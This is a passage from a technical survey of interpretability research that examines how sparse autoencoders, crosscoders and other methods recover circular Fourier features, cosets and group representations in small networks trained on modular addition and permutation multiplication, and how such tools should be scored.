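Its weakness is the L1 penalty. The two active values add up to |cos θ| + |sin θ|, which averages 4/π, or 1.27. Cutting the circle into arcs costs less. Suppose that n latents point in evenly spaced directions and that only the nearest one is active. If the activation lies at an angle φ from that direction, the best value for the latent is cos φ, which leaves a squared error of sin²φ. Averaging over the arc gives

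mean squared error = 1/2 − sin(2π/n) / (4π/n)

mean L1 cost = sin(π/n) / (π/n)

| Dictionary | Active latents | Mean squared error | Mean L1 cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 latents: plus and minus cosine and sine | 2 | 0 | 1.27 |
| 8 arcs | 1 | 0.050 | 0.97 |
| 24 arcs | 1 | 0.006 | 1.00 |

The total variance of the circle is 1, so eight arcs explain 95% of it and 24 arcs explain 99.4%.

Which of these dictionaries has the lower loss depends on λ, the strength of the L1 penalty. Ignoring shrinkage, 24 arcs beat the four-latent dictionary once λ exceeds about 0.02, and eight arcs do so above about 0.17. At λ = 0.1, the total losses are 0.105 for 24 arcs, 0.127 for the four latents and 0.147 for eight arcs. When unit vectors add up to another unit vector, their coefficients must sum to at least 1, so the L1 penalty on an exact reconstruction is at least λ. A dictionary with a few dozen arcs is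 already close to this minimum, and adding more latents lowers the loss by almost nothing.

A TopK encoder with k = 1 or a JumpReLU encoder with the right threshold (0.92 for eight arcs) can produce these arcs exactly. A plain ReLU latent's activation falls to zero towards the edge of its arc, so neighbouring arcs have to overlap, but the L1 penalty still falls towards 1 as the arcs become narrower.

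Mean-max cosine similarity, the score for learned vectors described earlier, would not detect this. With eight evenly spaced vectors, one always lies within 22.5 degrees of each true direction, so the score is at least 0.92. If the four-latent dictionary is rotated by 45 degrees, it still reconstructs the circle exactly with the same average L1 penalty, but it scores only 0.71. The score would therefore rank the arcs above the more compact description. This choice of axes is arbitrary, because a cosine shifted by any phase describes the circle equally well. A fairer test compares the plane spanned by the learned vectors with the plane of the circle.

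### A lookup table for 113 numbers

The real embedding has only 113 points, which lie on several circles at once, so a sparse autoencoder can use a more extreme solution. It can give each number its own latent, with a dictionary vector that points along that number's embedding. When the network reads the number 20, only the latent for 20 is active, and the reconstruction is exact. This solution has an L0 of 1, and its dictionary contains no sines or cosines.

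An ordinary encoder can implement this table. Suppose the embedding consists of the five key frequencies at equal strength A. The cosine similarity between two numbers' embeddings is then the sum of the five waves at their difference, divided by five. In the scoring example for 100 + 20, no wrong answer scored above 2.59 out of 5, so two different numbers never have a similarity above 0.52. A ReLU latent with a suitable offset can therefore activate for its own number and stay at zero for the other 112.

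A Fourier dictionary for the same embedding would use 20 latents, with about ten active on each input and an average L1 norm of 6.4A. The lookup table is also exact, and its L1 norm is 2.2A, the length of the embedding vector, so it has a lower training loss for any positive λ. It needs at least 113 latents, but an SAE on 128-dimensional activations would usually have more than that.

The lookup table would fail a test that compares its dictionary vectors with the sine and cosine directions, because each vector divides its length among five circles. Its similarity to any one cosine direction is therefore at most 1/√5, or about 0.45. A Fourier transform across all 113 dictionary vectors would still recover the five frequencies. Each latent identifies a number, and the structure that the algorithm relies on is in the arrangement of the dictionary vectors.

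A lookup table is less practical after the attention heads, where the activation depends on both numbers. It would need 12,769 latents, one for each pair. An SAE trained there would be a better test than one trained on the embedding, where a lookup table works too easily.

### SAEs on artificial circles

Experiments confirm that SAEs cut circles into arcs. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) used an L1 penalty to train ReLU SAEs on points from a unit circle. The circle is a feature manifold, meaning a feature whose values form a curve or surface instead of a single direction. SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents covered the circle with arcs, and adding latents kept lowering the total loss slightly until the SAE had dozens.

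Their main concern was that an SAE has a fixed number of latents, so each one used for another arc of a common circle is unavailable for a rare feature. They modelled how an SAE allocates its latents, assuming that the i-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to 1/i^(1+α) and that the loss on a manifold falls as 1/n^β when n latents represent it. If β is smaller than α, the number of features that an SAE with N latents discovers grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, ten times as many latents would discover five times as many features. In one simulation, a single common manifold took up most of the latents, and an SAE with 100 million latents discovered only 3 million features.

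Whether this happens depends on the shape of the manifold. Hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions gave a β of about 0.05, and the loss kept improving up to at least 10,000 latents. But when the points also varied in distance from the centre, from 0.5 to 2, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension. For a circle that means four latents, presumably the plus and minus directions of the compact dictionary. Michaud and colleagues consider varying distances more realistic for language models, but leave open whether real SAEs waste latents in this way.

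The encoder is a likely cause. To respond only on a narrow arc, a ReLU latent must subtract a fixed offset, which produces the right arc at only one distance. Without an offset, the latent scales correctly at every distance but is active on half the circle. JumpReLU has the same problem because its threshold is also fixed. TopK compares latents with each other, so it could in principle keep narrow arcs at all distances, but the experiments did not include it.

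By this reasoning, the addition network contains both cases. In the embedding, each number's point at a given frequency is a fixed distance from the centre, which favours arcs. In a network that averages the two embedded points, the averaged point's distance from the centre depends on a − b, so a ReLU SAE should be more likely to learn the four compact directions for the averaged points. No experiment seems to have tested this prediction.

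### Dictionaries trained on addition networks

At least two studies have trained SAEs on networks that do modular addition, and a third has trained crosscoders. None appears to have scored the latents against the network's Fourier features, although that would be the most direct test.

The network in *Low-Dimensional Execution Manifolds in Transformer Learning Dynamics* (2026) adds only certain marked values in a sequence. Typically, three to five of several hundred latents correlated strongly with the number of markers or the positions of the marked tokens. Setting these latents to zero hardly changed the network's accuracy at any stage of training. The paper concludes that the addition is spread over a low-dimensional surface and does not decompose into sparse features. The ablation does not establish this, because it removed only latents that tracked the markers, and other latents could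 still have held sines and cosines of the values.

The second study, *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), uses SAEs to measure how much superposition a network contains. One test case is a network that learns addition modulo 53 from 40% of the pairs. It has 48 neurons and represents each number with a 12-dimensional embedding. Each frequency's circle takes up two dimensions, so at most six of the 26 possible frequencies could have separate planes in that embedding. The superposition measure doesn't directly compare latents with frequencies, although a network this small would suit that comparison.

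A crosscoder learns one set of latents that rebuilds the activations of several layers at once. A neuron's input is the sum of contributions from each active latent. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) measures the largest contribution as a share of the total, ignoring signs. If three latents contribute 0.6, −0.3 and 0.1, the share is 60%. In ordinary crosscoders for TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small language model that writes children's stories, the average share was 30%.

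The researchers then added a penalty on every contribution except the largest. In the story model, the share rose to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction loss, and it could reach 92% with a loss 25% higher. When they repeated the experiment on a one-layer transformer for modular addition, reconstruction loss rose sharply past 60%, which they took as a breakdown.

They had expected a limit, because each neuron in this network depends on at least a sine and a cosine, and the computation requires both. In a rough calculation, if a neuron reads the cosine and sine of one angle with equal weight through the four compact latents, the larger contribution averages 72% of the total. If a and b have separate latents, the average falls below 40%. The observed 60% lies between these values.

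The result therefore fits the known mechanism, and the comparison with the story model suggests that the limit comes from the addition network and not from crosscoders in general. The result also counts against a lookup table at the neurons, because with one latent for each pair of numbers, a single latent could have supplied the entire input. It doesn't show that the latents were sines and cosines, since other overlapping latents could produce the same limit.

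### Circles and other curves in language models

Language models provide the clearest success so far. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues looked for multi-dimensional features that cannot be split into separate one-dimensional ones. They trained an SAE on a model's activations and clustered latents with similar dictionary vectors. For each cluster, they reconstructed the activations from its latents alone and examined their shape. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, some clusters produced circles with the days of the week or the months of the year in order.

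Engels and colleagues also tested whether models use such circles. Working out which day comes four days after Friday is addition modulo 7, and the same task with months is addition modulo 12. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, they moved the model's hidden state along the circle, and the answer changed as expected for the new position. This is evidence that the circle is a variable in the computation. It does not validate any single latent, because the SAE only helped to locate the circle. It also does not show that the models add days with the Clock algorithm, since a network could use the same circle in several ways.

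The success depended on looking at groups of latents. A later study asked how well SAEs represent such shapes in general. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three outcomes:

- Capture means that a small, fixed group of latents rebuilds the whole manifold, with no more latents than the manifold's space has dimensions.
- Shattering means that different latents cover different regions, with almost no overlap.
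- Dilution means that many overlapping latents are active at each point, and no small group accounts for the whole shape.

For the circle, the compact dictionary comes closest to capture, and the arcs are an example of shattering. Strictly, capture allows only two latents for a circle. An SAE could meet this limit by using its decoder offset to shift the circle so that neither coordinate is ever negative, but the average L1 norm of the latents would then be 2.

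Bhalla and colleagues first tested TopK SAEs with 512 latents on artificial data. They placed 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals, in a 128-dimensional space and mixed a few of them into each activation. The SAEs captured the shapes best when about four latents could be active at once. With fewer, individual latents represented several unrelated shapes, and with more, the SAEs moved into dilution. The right L0 therefore matters for curved features, as it did for the simple directions in the previous section.

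They then trained five kinds of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and kept those that explained more than 85% of the variance. For each manifold, they selected latents one at a time, always taking the one that explained the most remaining variance. Explained variance kept rising until the number of latents was well above the manifold's dimension, then levelled off. This places the SAEs in the dilution regime, because their good reconstruction preserved the shapes only across many partly redundant latents.

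Some of these latents were nonetheless periodic. For calendar years, most SAEs learned some latents that activate every ten years, tracking the last digit, and others that track the decade. This resembles a description by periods, though the latents respond in localised bumps rather than smooth waves. For the days of the week, different latents dominated different parts of the circle. TopK SAEs divided the space by angle and L1 SAEs divided it by straight cuts, as one would expect given that TopK encoders rank latents and L1 encoders subtract an offset.

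### Finding the latents that belong together

If an SAE has spread a circle over many latents, someone who doesn't know about the circle has to find the right group. Engels and colleagues used the similarity of dictionary vectors. Bhalla and colleagues tested this measure on colours, weekdays and temperature, with the three best latents for each, and it failed to separate the groups. Two other measures worked best. One was how often a latent is active when another is. The other came from an Ising model, which physicists use to describe interacting magnets:

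p(s) ∝ exp(Σ J_ij s_i s_j + Σ h_i s_i)

s_i is 1 if latent i is active and −1 if it is not, and h_i accounts for how often it is active overall. The coupling J_ij measures the direct link between two latents after controlling for all the others. Latents that capture a shape together have positive couplings. Latents that cover different regions of it have strongly negative couplings, because when one is active the other is less likely to be. Both signs therefore indicate that two latents belong to the same shape.

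The two studies disagree less than they seem to. If the dictionary divides the circle evenly into 12 months, neighbouring vectors have a similarity of 0.87, so a clustering method can link them around the circle. For seven weekdays the similarity is 0.62. In the compact dictionary, the cosine and sine latents are at right angles, so their similarity is 0 and their directions don't connect them. Clustering by direction should therefore work best when the SAE has divided the circle finely, and worst when it has found the most compact description. Bhalla and colleagues compared only nine latents, too few to say how often each measure would succeed.

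Using the Ising couplings and no labels, they recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias. They also found a group they had not been looking for, which tracks uncertainty in scientific measurements. They still call such searches a workaround, because many latents respond to parts of several shapes, which blurs the groups.

### Methods without a sparsity constraint

Two other methods have had some success finding the Fourier features in the same kind of network, though one of the strongest numbers is less specific than it appears. If these methods do find the features, the difficulty lies in how SAEs search for them rather than in the network.

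Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, used the network's gradients instead of its activations. The empirical neural tangent kernel measures how similarly two inputs depend on the network's weights:

K_ij(x₁, x₂) = Σ_μ (∂f_i(x₁)/∂W_μ) · (∂f_j(x₂)/∂W_μ)

In this formula, f_i is the score for output i, and the sum runs over all the weights W_μ. The kernel value for two inputs is large when a small change to the weights would alter their scores in the same way. The kernel's leading eigenvectors assign a number to each input, so they are candidate features. Lin compared the space they span with the space of the known features by adding up the squared similarities between the two sets of directions. The total equals the dimension of the feature space when the match is perfect, and rotating a circle therefore does not lower it.

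The first test used an attention-free network that added modulo 29. The kernel had two blocks of 56 large eigenvalues. The first block matched the sines and cosines of a with a score of 27.54 out of 28, and the second matched those of a + b with a score of 26.53. Random directions scored about 1.8.

These scores show that the first block depends on each number separately and that the second depends on their sum and difference, but the test could not have distinguished Fourier features from any other functions of those quantities. A function of a is a list of 29 values, and the functions with zero average form a 28-dimensional space. The sines and cosines at all 14 frequencies span that space, so a lookup table for the 29 numbers, with its averages removed, would also score 28.

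The first block already matched before training, which Lin traced to how the network reads its inputs. The second block's match with a + b was small at first and grew fastest around the time the network began to generalise, so only the second block is evidence of something that training produced.

The test on a transformer is more specific, because that network used only two of the 14 frequencies, 1 and 12. The sines and cosines of the sum at these frequencies span four dimensions, and the leading eigenvectors at the output layer scored 3.97 out of 4, while random directions scored 0.14. At other layers, the eigenvectors scored 3.86 or more for the features of the individual numbers being added. Here the kernel singled out the frequencies in use. The score does not show that it separated frequency 1 from frequency 12, since any mixture of the four dimensions would score the same. Lin acknowledges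 that the evidence is also correlational, because no intervention tested whether these directions affect the network's answers.

*The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) started from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which activations vary most. It then rotated and rescaled these directions according to their effects on the next layer, and dropped those without any effect. The paper tested this method on five transformers trained from different random weights to add modulo 113. A direction counted as a success if a single Fourier term explained more than 90% of its variance. The table gives the number of successes among 30 directions, the top ten from each of three layers.

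| Method | First network | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | Total (of 150) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Interaction Basis | 14 | 13 | 18 | 16 | 13 | 74 |
| PCA | 16 | 13 | 18 | 16 | 5 | 68 |

The new method had a clear advantage in only one network. PCA, which does not take the computation into account, found nearly as many single-frequency directions. This is not very surprising, because waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated over the full set of numbers, so PCA separates them automatically if they occupy separate planes and differ in strength. It would not reliably separate two frequencies of equal strength. Bushnaq and colleagues did not expect directions near the output to contain only one frequency, so a perfect score is not the right target.

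The Local Interaction Basis left out more irrelevant directions than PCA. In the middle layer, PCA included about 14 across the five networks, compared with three for the new basis. The new basis also needed fewer connections than PCA to keep 99.9% accuracy, across the attention layer in all five networks but across the MLP in only three. In the clearest example, an automatic grouping of the connections mostly separated the frequencies 49, 38 and 36, but it did not separate frequencies reliably in the other networks.

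Linear methods can therefore recover much of the Fourier structure, and if an SAE misses it, sparsity is the most likely reason. Five circles need only ten dimensions, so the addition network can store them in its 128-dimensional activations without the superposition that SAEs are meant to undo. Language models differ in this respect, and the directions that the Local Interaction Basis found in them were no easier for people to interpret than those from PCA. Its success on modular addition is therefore no reason to prefer it to SAEs elsewhere.

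### The Pizza algorithm and its neurons

The Pizza algorithm poses a problem beyond how to describe a circle, because its main step may have no natural description as a list of features, sparse or not.

The first step, as described earlier, is to average the two embedded points. For the cosine this gives the following, and the sine has the same form:

(cos(wa) + cos(wb)) / 2 = cos(w(a−b)/2) · cos(w(a+b)/2)

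The average therefore lies at the angle w(a+b)/2, half the sum's angle, or on the opposite side of the circle when the first factor is negative. Its distance from the centre depends on the difference a − b. Doubling the angle gives w(a+b) in either case, because a displacement of half a circle becomes a full turn.

A layer of ReLU neurons can double an angle by numerical integration, the method of finding the area under a curve by adding up thin strips. Write s for w(a+b). Over a full turn of φ,

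∫ ReLU(cos(s/2 + φ)) · cos(2φ) dφ = (2/3) · cos(s)

Each neuron supplies one strip of the integral. Neuron i has its own phase φ_i and receives cos(s/2 + φ_i) as input, and its output has a weight proportional to cos(2φ_i). A second set of weights, proportional to sin(2φ_i), gives the sine in the same way, up to sign. When s is 60 degrees, the exact integral is 0.333. The sum is 0.288 with eight neurons whose phases are evenly spaced, and 0.332 with 16. The distance from the centre multiplies every neuron's input equally, so it changes the size of the result but not its angle, which is why the Pizza network's logits shrink for some pairs of numbers.

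Yip, Agrawal and colleagues give this kind of account in *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024). According to *Interactions between crosscoder features*, that work and a related one on other groups showed that such explanations can be used to prove bounds on a network's performance, and that more detailed explanations give better bounds. The integral thus describes something real about the network, and a tool that missed it would give an incomplete explanation.

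An SAE trained on these neurons would have trouble partly because they are not sparse, since about half of them have a positive input at any moment. Also, most of the reconstruction error that the SAE is trained to reduce has no bearing on the answer. In an idealised layer with a fixed distance from the centre, waves at the half-angle s/2 account for 84% of the variance in the neurons' activations, and waves at s for only 15%, but the output weights cancel the half-angle waves completely.

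The third difficulty is that no single neuron represents a meaningful quantity, and better training would not change this. If every phase shifted by the same small amount and the output weights shifted to match, each neuron would respond differently but the layer would compute the same function. An SAE might find arcs of the half-angle, and a dense method might find waves at s/2 and s. Both could describe the activations correctly, but neither description would include the rule the layer uses to get from s/2 to s. That rule is a relation between each neuron's input phase and its output weight across the whole layer, and the activations do not contain the output weights. No published experiment appears to have trained an SAE on a Pizza network, so this is an argument rather than a finding.

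The difficulty may extend well beyond networks with constant attention. Zhong and colleagues presented Clock and Pizza as different algorithms and reported that some networks run several such algorithms in parallel. *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* uses the same transformer designs to re-examine whether the two are separate. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found a flat disc of the Pizza kind at the inputs to the neurons even in the published Clock network. If they are right, that network, the standard example of a known mechanism, also relies on many neurons to combine the two numbers, and a search for cos(w(a+b)) among individual neurons would look for the answer before the network has computed it.

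## Cosets and representations in networks that multiply group elements

Modular addition is one case of a broader task, combining two elements of a group. A group is a set with an associative rule that combines any two elements into a third. One element, the identity, changes nothing, and every element has an inverse that undoes it. The numbers modulo 113 form a group under addition. The 120 ways of rearranging five objects form another, called S5, in which the product ab means doing b first, then a. Unlike in addition, the order usually matters.

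A subgroup is a smaller set of elements that forms a group under the same rule. For example, if the places are numbered 0 to 4, there are 20 permutations in S5 that move the object in each place x to place mx + n modulo 5, where m is not zero. These form a subgroup because doing any two in succession gives one of the 20. Multiplying all 20 by a permutation outside the subgroup gives 20 new permutations, which form a coset. S5 divides into six non-overlapping cosets, including the subgroup itself.

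In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained small networks to multiply permutations and found a neuron whose response to the first permutation was nearly constant on each of the six cosets. Nearly all the other neurons showed the same pattern on the cosets of some subgroup.

### Multiplying by tracking cosets

In these networks, each of the two permutations has its own embedding. Both embeddings feed one layer of ReLU neurons, with no attention, and an output matrix turns their activations into 120 logits. A neuron's input is therefore a sum L(a) + R(b), where L depends only on the first permutation, a, and R only on the second, b.

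Parity gives the simplest version of the mechanism. A permutation is even if an even number of swaps produces it, and odd otherwise. A product is odd exactly when one factor is even and the other is odd. Suppose L is +1 for even permutations and −1 for odd ones, and R has the opposite signs. Then L + R is 0 when the factors have the same parity, and +2 or −2 when they differ. ReLU turns the −2 into 0, so a second neuron with opposite signs has to detect that case. Every network that Stander and colleagues trained had at least two neurons for parity.

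Parity alone leaves 60 candidate answers. Other neurons narrow these down by tracking where the product moves a single object. The neuron below indicates whether the product moves the object in place 5 to place 1.

| Intermediate place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R(b), if b moves the object in place 5 here | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| L(a), if a moves the object here to place 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

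Each row divides the 120 permutations into five cosets of 24. If b moves the object in place 5 to place 4, and a moves it from place 4 to place 1, the neuron's input is 2 − 2 = 0. If a instead moves the object in place 2 to place 1, the input is 2 + 2 = 4. The input is zero only when the two intermediate places are the same, which is exactly when the product moves the object from place 5 to place 1.

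If the neuron is active, the product therefore does not make this move. Silence is less informative, because ReLU also silences the neuron when the sum is negative. Of the 25 equally common combinations of places, five give a sum of zero, ten a positive sum and ten a negative one, so the product makes the move in only a third of the cases where the neuron is silent. A partner neuron with reversed signs is active for the ten negative combinations, so both neurons are silent exactly when the product makes the move.

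Each of the 25 pairs of starting and finishing places has a switch that, when active, lowers the logits of all 24 permutations that make that move. The correct answer makes five of the 25 moves, and only the switches for those five are inactive. Any other permutation differs from the correct answer in at least two places, so at least two switches lower its logit.

To find such neurons, Stander and colleagues scored each neuron by adding up its variance within each coset and dividing the total by its overall variance. For the six cosets of the 20-element subgroup, random values would give a score of about 5.7. The neuron they first noticed scored 2.96 after 100,000 training steps and less than 0.00001 after 130,000. They calculated the score for all 156 subgroups of S5 and all 1,455 of S6, the group of permutations of six objects. In 228 networks, more than 99.2% of neurons scored below 1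 for at least one subgroup, and most of these scored below a millionth. Removing the remaining neurons left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S5 networks.

Interventions also had the effects expected from the mechanism. Reversing the sign of either L or R alone cut accuracy to 0%, while reversing both left it at 100%. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value, which lets one neuron compute what would otherwise take two, lowered the loss even though the networks had not been trained with it.

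### Multiplying matrices instead

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) had already studied the same networks in *A Toy Model of Universality* and reached a different conclusion. Their account uses representations, which assign a matrix to every group element so that multiplying the matrices matches multiplying the elements. For addition modulo 113, the representations are 2×2 rotation matrices, one family for each frequency, and their entries are the Fourier features. An irreducible representation is one that cannot be split into smaller ones. S5 has seven, with matrices of size 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6.

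The proposed algorithm, with ρ for the representation, has three steps:

1. The embeddings turn a and b into the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. The neurons multiply them, which gives ρ(ab).
3. The output matrix scores each candidate c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹).

The trace is largest for the identity matrix, so the correct answer has the highest score. For rotation matrices the trace is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), which makes the Clock algorithm a special case of this method.

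The S5 network that Chughtai and colleagues examined most closely relied almost entirely on two representations, parity (1×1 matrices) and the "standard" representation (4×4 matrices). Together they explained all the variance of both embeddings to within rounding, and their predicted traces explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Removing the directions for the standard ρ(ab) from the neurons' activations raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing, while removing the directions for ρ(a) and ρ(b) did not raise it.

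Coset tracking would also produce much of this apparently strong evidence for matrix multiplication. In the standard representation, the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹) equals the number of places on which ab and c agree, minus one. It is 4 for the correct answer, 2 for a permutation that agrees on three places and −1 for one that agrees on none. The number of places on which ab and c agree is also the number of place-to-place cosets that contain both. A network that counts shared cosets therefore has logits that follow the trace, even though it doesn't multiply matrices.

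The ablation has the same weakness, because the 16 entries of ρ(ab) and a constant span the same 17-dimensional space of functions as the 25 statements of the form "ab moves the object in place i to place j". Removing all directions for ρ(ab) therefore also removes all linearly encoded information about these cosets from the neurons' activations.

Stander and colleagues found no sign of matrix multiplication apart from the 1×1 case. They also pointed to facts that the matrix account does not predict, such as the coset structure of individual neurons. The output weights of neurons for the same coset had an average correlation of 81.4%. The correlation was about zero for neurons whose subgroups were only of the same type, such as "fixes place 1" and "fixes place 2", although such neurons often share a representation.

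### An account that covers both, and a test of it

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, found that both groups had described real properties of the neurons. Their explanation starts from five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, arranged like the corners of a tetrahedron with one more dimension and one more corner. Every matrix of the standard representation permutes these five vectors. A neuron's response to a permutation g is

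a · ρ(g)b

where b is one of the five vectors and a is a fixed vector (not the input permutation). Since ρ(g)b is always one of the same five vectors, the response has at most five values, one for each coset. It is also a weighted sum of entries of ρ(g). Wu and colleagues proved that any function with both properties has this form, for the appropriate representation and set of vectors.

The combined account is more specific than the coset account alone. In the earlier example, matching places would still cancel if 1 were added to all the neuron's values of L and subtracted from all its values of R. The combined account rules this out because the five values must add up to zero, as 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 do. It also requires a neuron for every ordered pair of the five vectors, 25 in all, with the same vector a throughout. This requirement explains why networks learn the standard representation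 of S5 more often than the other one with 4×4 matrices, which had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. The smallest usable set of vectors has five members for the standard representation and ten for the other, which would require 100 neurons.

Wu and colleagues tested the rival explanations by how well each could be used to guarantee a network's accuracy. Their program builds an idealised network from an explanation and calculates how far its correct logit exceeds the others. It then bounds how much the real network's logits can differ from the ideal ones. If the margin is larger than this bound for a pair of inputs, the real network must answer that pair correctly. Running the network on all 14,400 pairs gives its exact accuracy without any explanation, so an explanation is useful here only if it makes the proof faster than that.

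Across 100 networks trained on S5, checking every pair took 2.20 seconds on average. The combined account gave a guarantee in 0.75 seconds, and the guarantee averaged 50.4%. It was near 100% for about half the networks and 0% for most of the others. On inspection, 45% of the networks departed from the account, for example because the value of *a* varied between neurons. For the other 55%, the mean guarantee was 91.7%. The coset account gave a guarantee of 0% for every network.

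That zero shows that knowing each neuron's cosets is not enough to derive the network's answers. It doesn't refute the coset account, because the program has to assume the worst wherever an explanation leaves something open, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been too strong. They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that the coset account could not describe, and the results went in the same direction as the originals. Passing those interventions is therefore weak evidence for the account, although failing them could have ruled it out.

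### What to score a tool against

For scoring an automated method, the dispute matters less for the neurons' inputs than for how the neurons combine them. All the networks that Wu and colleagues examined had both coset structure and a single representation per neuron, so a tool that reports either has found something real. Only about half of these networks have an accepted explanation of how the neurons combine the two permutations. Failing to find ρ(ab) as a matrix should therefore not lower a tool's score.

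The type of score can also determine in advance which tool does best. The 25 place-to-place cosets span the same space as the standard representation and a constant, so a comparison of subspaces gives both descriptions a perfect score. Matching latents one by one favours a tool that finds whichever features are used as the reference, cosets or matrix entries. Matrix entries, like sines and cosines, also depend on an arbitrary choice of axes.

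The mechanism that a tool should find again depends on the network. Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks on S5, changing only the random seed, and the networks learned different numbers and combinations of representations. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists the distribution of learned representations as an open problem. The outcome may be more predictable under some training conditions. In *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) used only the multiplication table of S5 to calculate two 16-dimensional subspaces where a network's embeddings might end up. All 20 of their networks favoured the subspace that the coset mechanism uses.

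Two of their results show how scoring could mislead. The typical network ended with about 90% of its embedding's squared size in that subspace, but eight of the 20 had only 33% to 58% there and still generalised fully. A dictionary could therefore reconstruct much of such an embedding without describing anything the task needs. When Jeong and colleagues confined embeddings to a coset basis covering only part of the subspace, the networks never generalised, while the full coset construction worked as well as the subspace itself, so a tool that finds only a few cosets, even perfectly, has not found a working mechanism.

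### The wrong basis can hide a simple algorithm

As described earlier, modular multiplication seemed to use every frequency until each number was replaced by its discrete logarithm. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) had applied the ordinary Fourier transform to transformers that multiply modulo 97. The embeddings used all frequencies about equally, and their cosine components were much stronger than their sine components.

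Modulo 113 with base 3, the logarithm of 9 is 2 and the logarithm of 27 is 3. Multiplying 9 by 27 gives 243, which leaves a remainder of 17, and the logarithm of 17 is 5, the sum of the two logarithms. *The Discrete-Log Clock* reports that replacing the numbers with their logarithms raised the Gini coefficient of the frequency strengths from 0.07 to 0.58. This coefficient is 0 when all frequencies are equally strong and near 1 when a few dominate. Four key frequencies emerged, and the number of neurons tuned to a single frequency rose from 0 to 496 of 512. About 80% of random seeds led to this mechanism.

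A classical result on Gauss sums explains why the ordinary spectrum looked flat. A single wave in the discrete logarithm, with its sine and cosine taken together, has equal strength at every non-zero ordinary frequency, so even a network with one key frequency would appear to use them all. The excess of cosines may arise because three of the four key frequencies modulo 113 (2, 8, 47 and 56) are even. The numbers a and −a are half a cycle apart in the logarithm, so a wave with an even frequency has the same value at both, and its ordinary transform contains only cosines.

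Some of these waves are also coset features. At frequency 56, the cosine is +1 for even logarithms and −1 for odd ones, so it separates the squares modulo 113 from the non-squares, the two cosets of the subgroup of squares. The frequency 8 wave has 14 distinct positions, each shared by a coset of eight numbers. Only frequency 47 gives every number its own position.

When the modulus is not prime, even discrete logarithms are not enough, because some numbers have no inverse. In *Multiplication Beyond Groups*, Chen, Hasan and colleagues (2026) studied multiplication modulo 165. They sorted the numbers into eight classes by their greatest common divisor with 165, and each class forms a group. In the largest class, 8 of 79 frequencies accounted for 97% of the variation in the embeddings. They acknowledge that the evidence is correlational, since they have not yet tested it with interventions.

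*Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis* (2026) tracked transformers as they trained on permutations, symmetries of a polygon and modular multiplication. It detected structure earlier in training with each group's own representations than with a generic Fourier basis.

An SAE can be trained without any of these coordinates. Renaming the input numbers does not change the activations, so the SAE would learn the same dictionary under any labelling. But a researcher who plots a latent against the ordinary numbers may see noise and reject it, even though the same latent would form a clean wave when plotted against the logarithms.

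### Approximate cosets and square waves

Addition modulo a prime has no useful cosets, since the only subgroups are the whole group and the identity alone. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* therefore loosens the definition. Modulo 66, a cosine of frequency 11 repeats every six numbers, so it is constant on each of the six cosets of numbers with the same remainder after division by 6. Modulo 67, adding 6 shifts the cosine's angle by only 1/67 of a turn, so 0, 6, 12 and 18 have similar but not identical cosines. The paper calls a run of such numbers an approximate coset. It proves that a ReLU neuron with sinusoidal weights is active only on an approximate coset that contains the correct answer.

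Each frequency then narrows down the answer, as remainders do in the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, a number below 91 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13 must be 10. The paper presents this as a common template for the Clock and Pizza algorithms, and conjectures that networks for every group use exact or approximate cosets. Networks trained modulo 66 favoured frequencies that give exact cosets, which supports the idea. However, they often learned only one such frequency alongside others, and neurons with exact-coset frequencies behaved like the rest. Groups between cyclic groups and full permutation groups remain untested.

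The definition is also very permissive. Modulo 67, the frequency 11 cosine is positive on 33 numbers, almost half the total, and these count as one approximate coset. Any shorter run of steps also counts, so the arcs into which SAEs divide circles are approximate cosets too. An SAE that appears to have missed the sine and cosine could therefore be judged fully successful if the same network is described in terms of approximate cosets.

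The shape of the waves can differ as well. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) trained ReLU networks without attention or a separate embedding to add modulo 97. The input weights of most neurons formed nearly square waves, with one positive level, one negative level and intermediate values only where the sign changed. Swaroop also built networks with 256 neurons by hand. Square input waves and cosine output waves gave 98.5% accuracy, compared with 97.9% for cosines throughout. With a quadratic activation instead of ReLU, cosines did better.

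A best-fitting cosine explains 8/π², or 81%, of the variance of a perfect square wave, so a tool that recovered these weights exactly would still fail Bushnaq and colleagues' 90% test for a single Fourier term. Precision and recall suit square-wave weights better, because a square wave divides the numbers into two sets.

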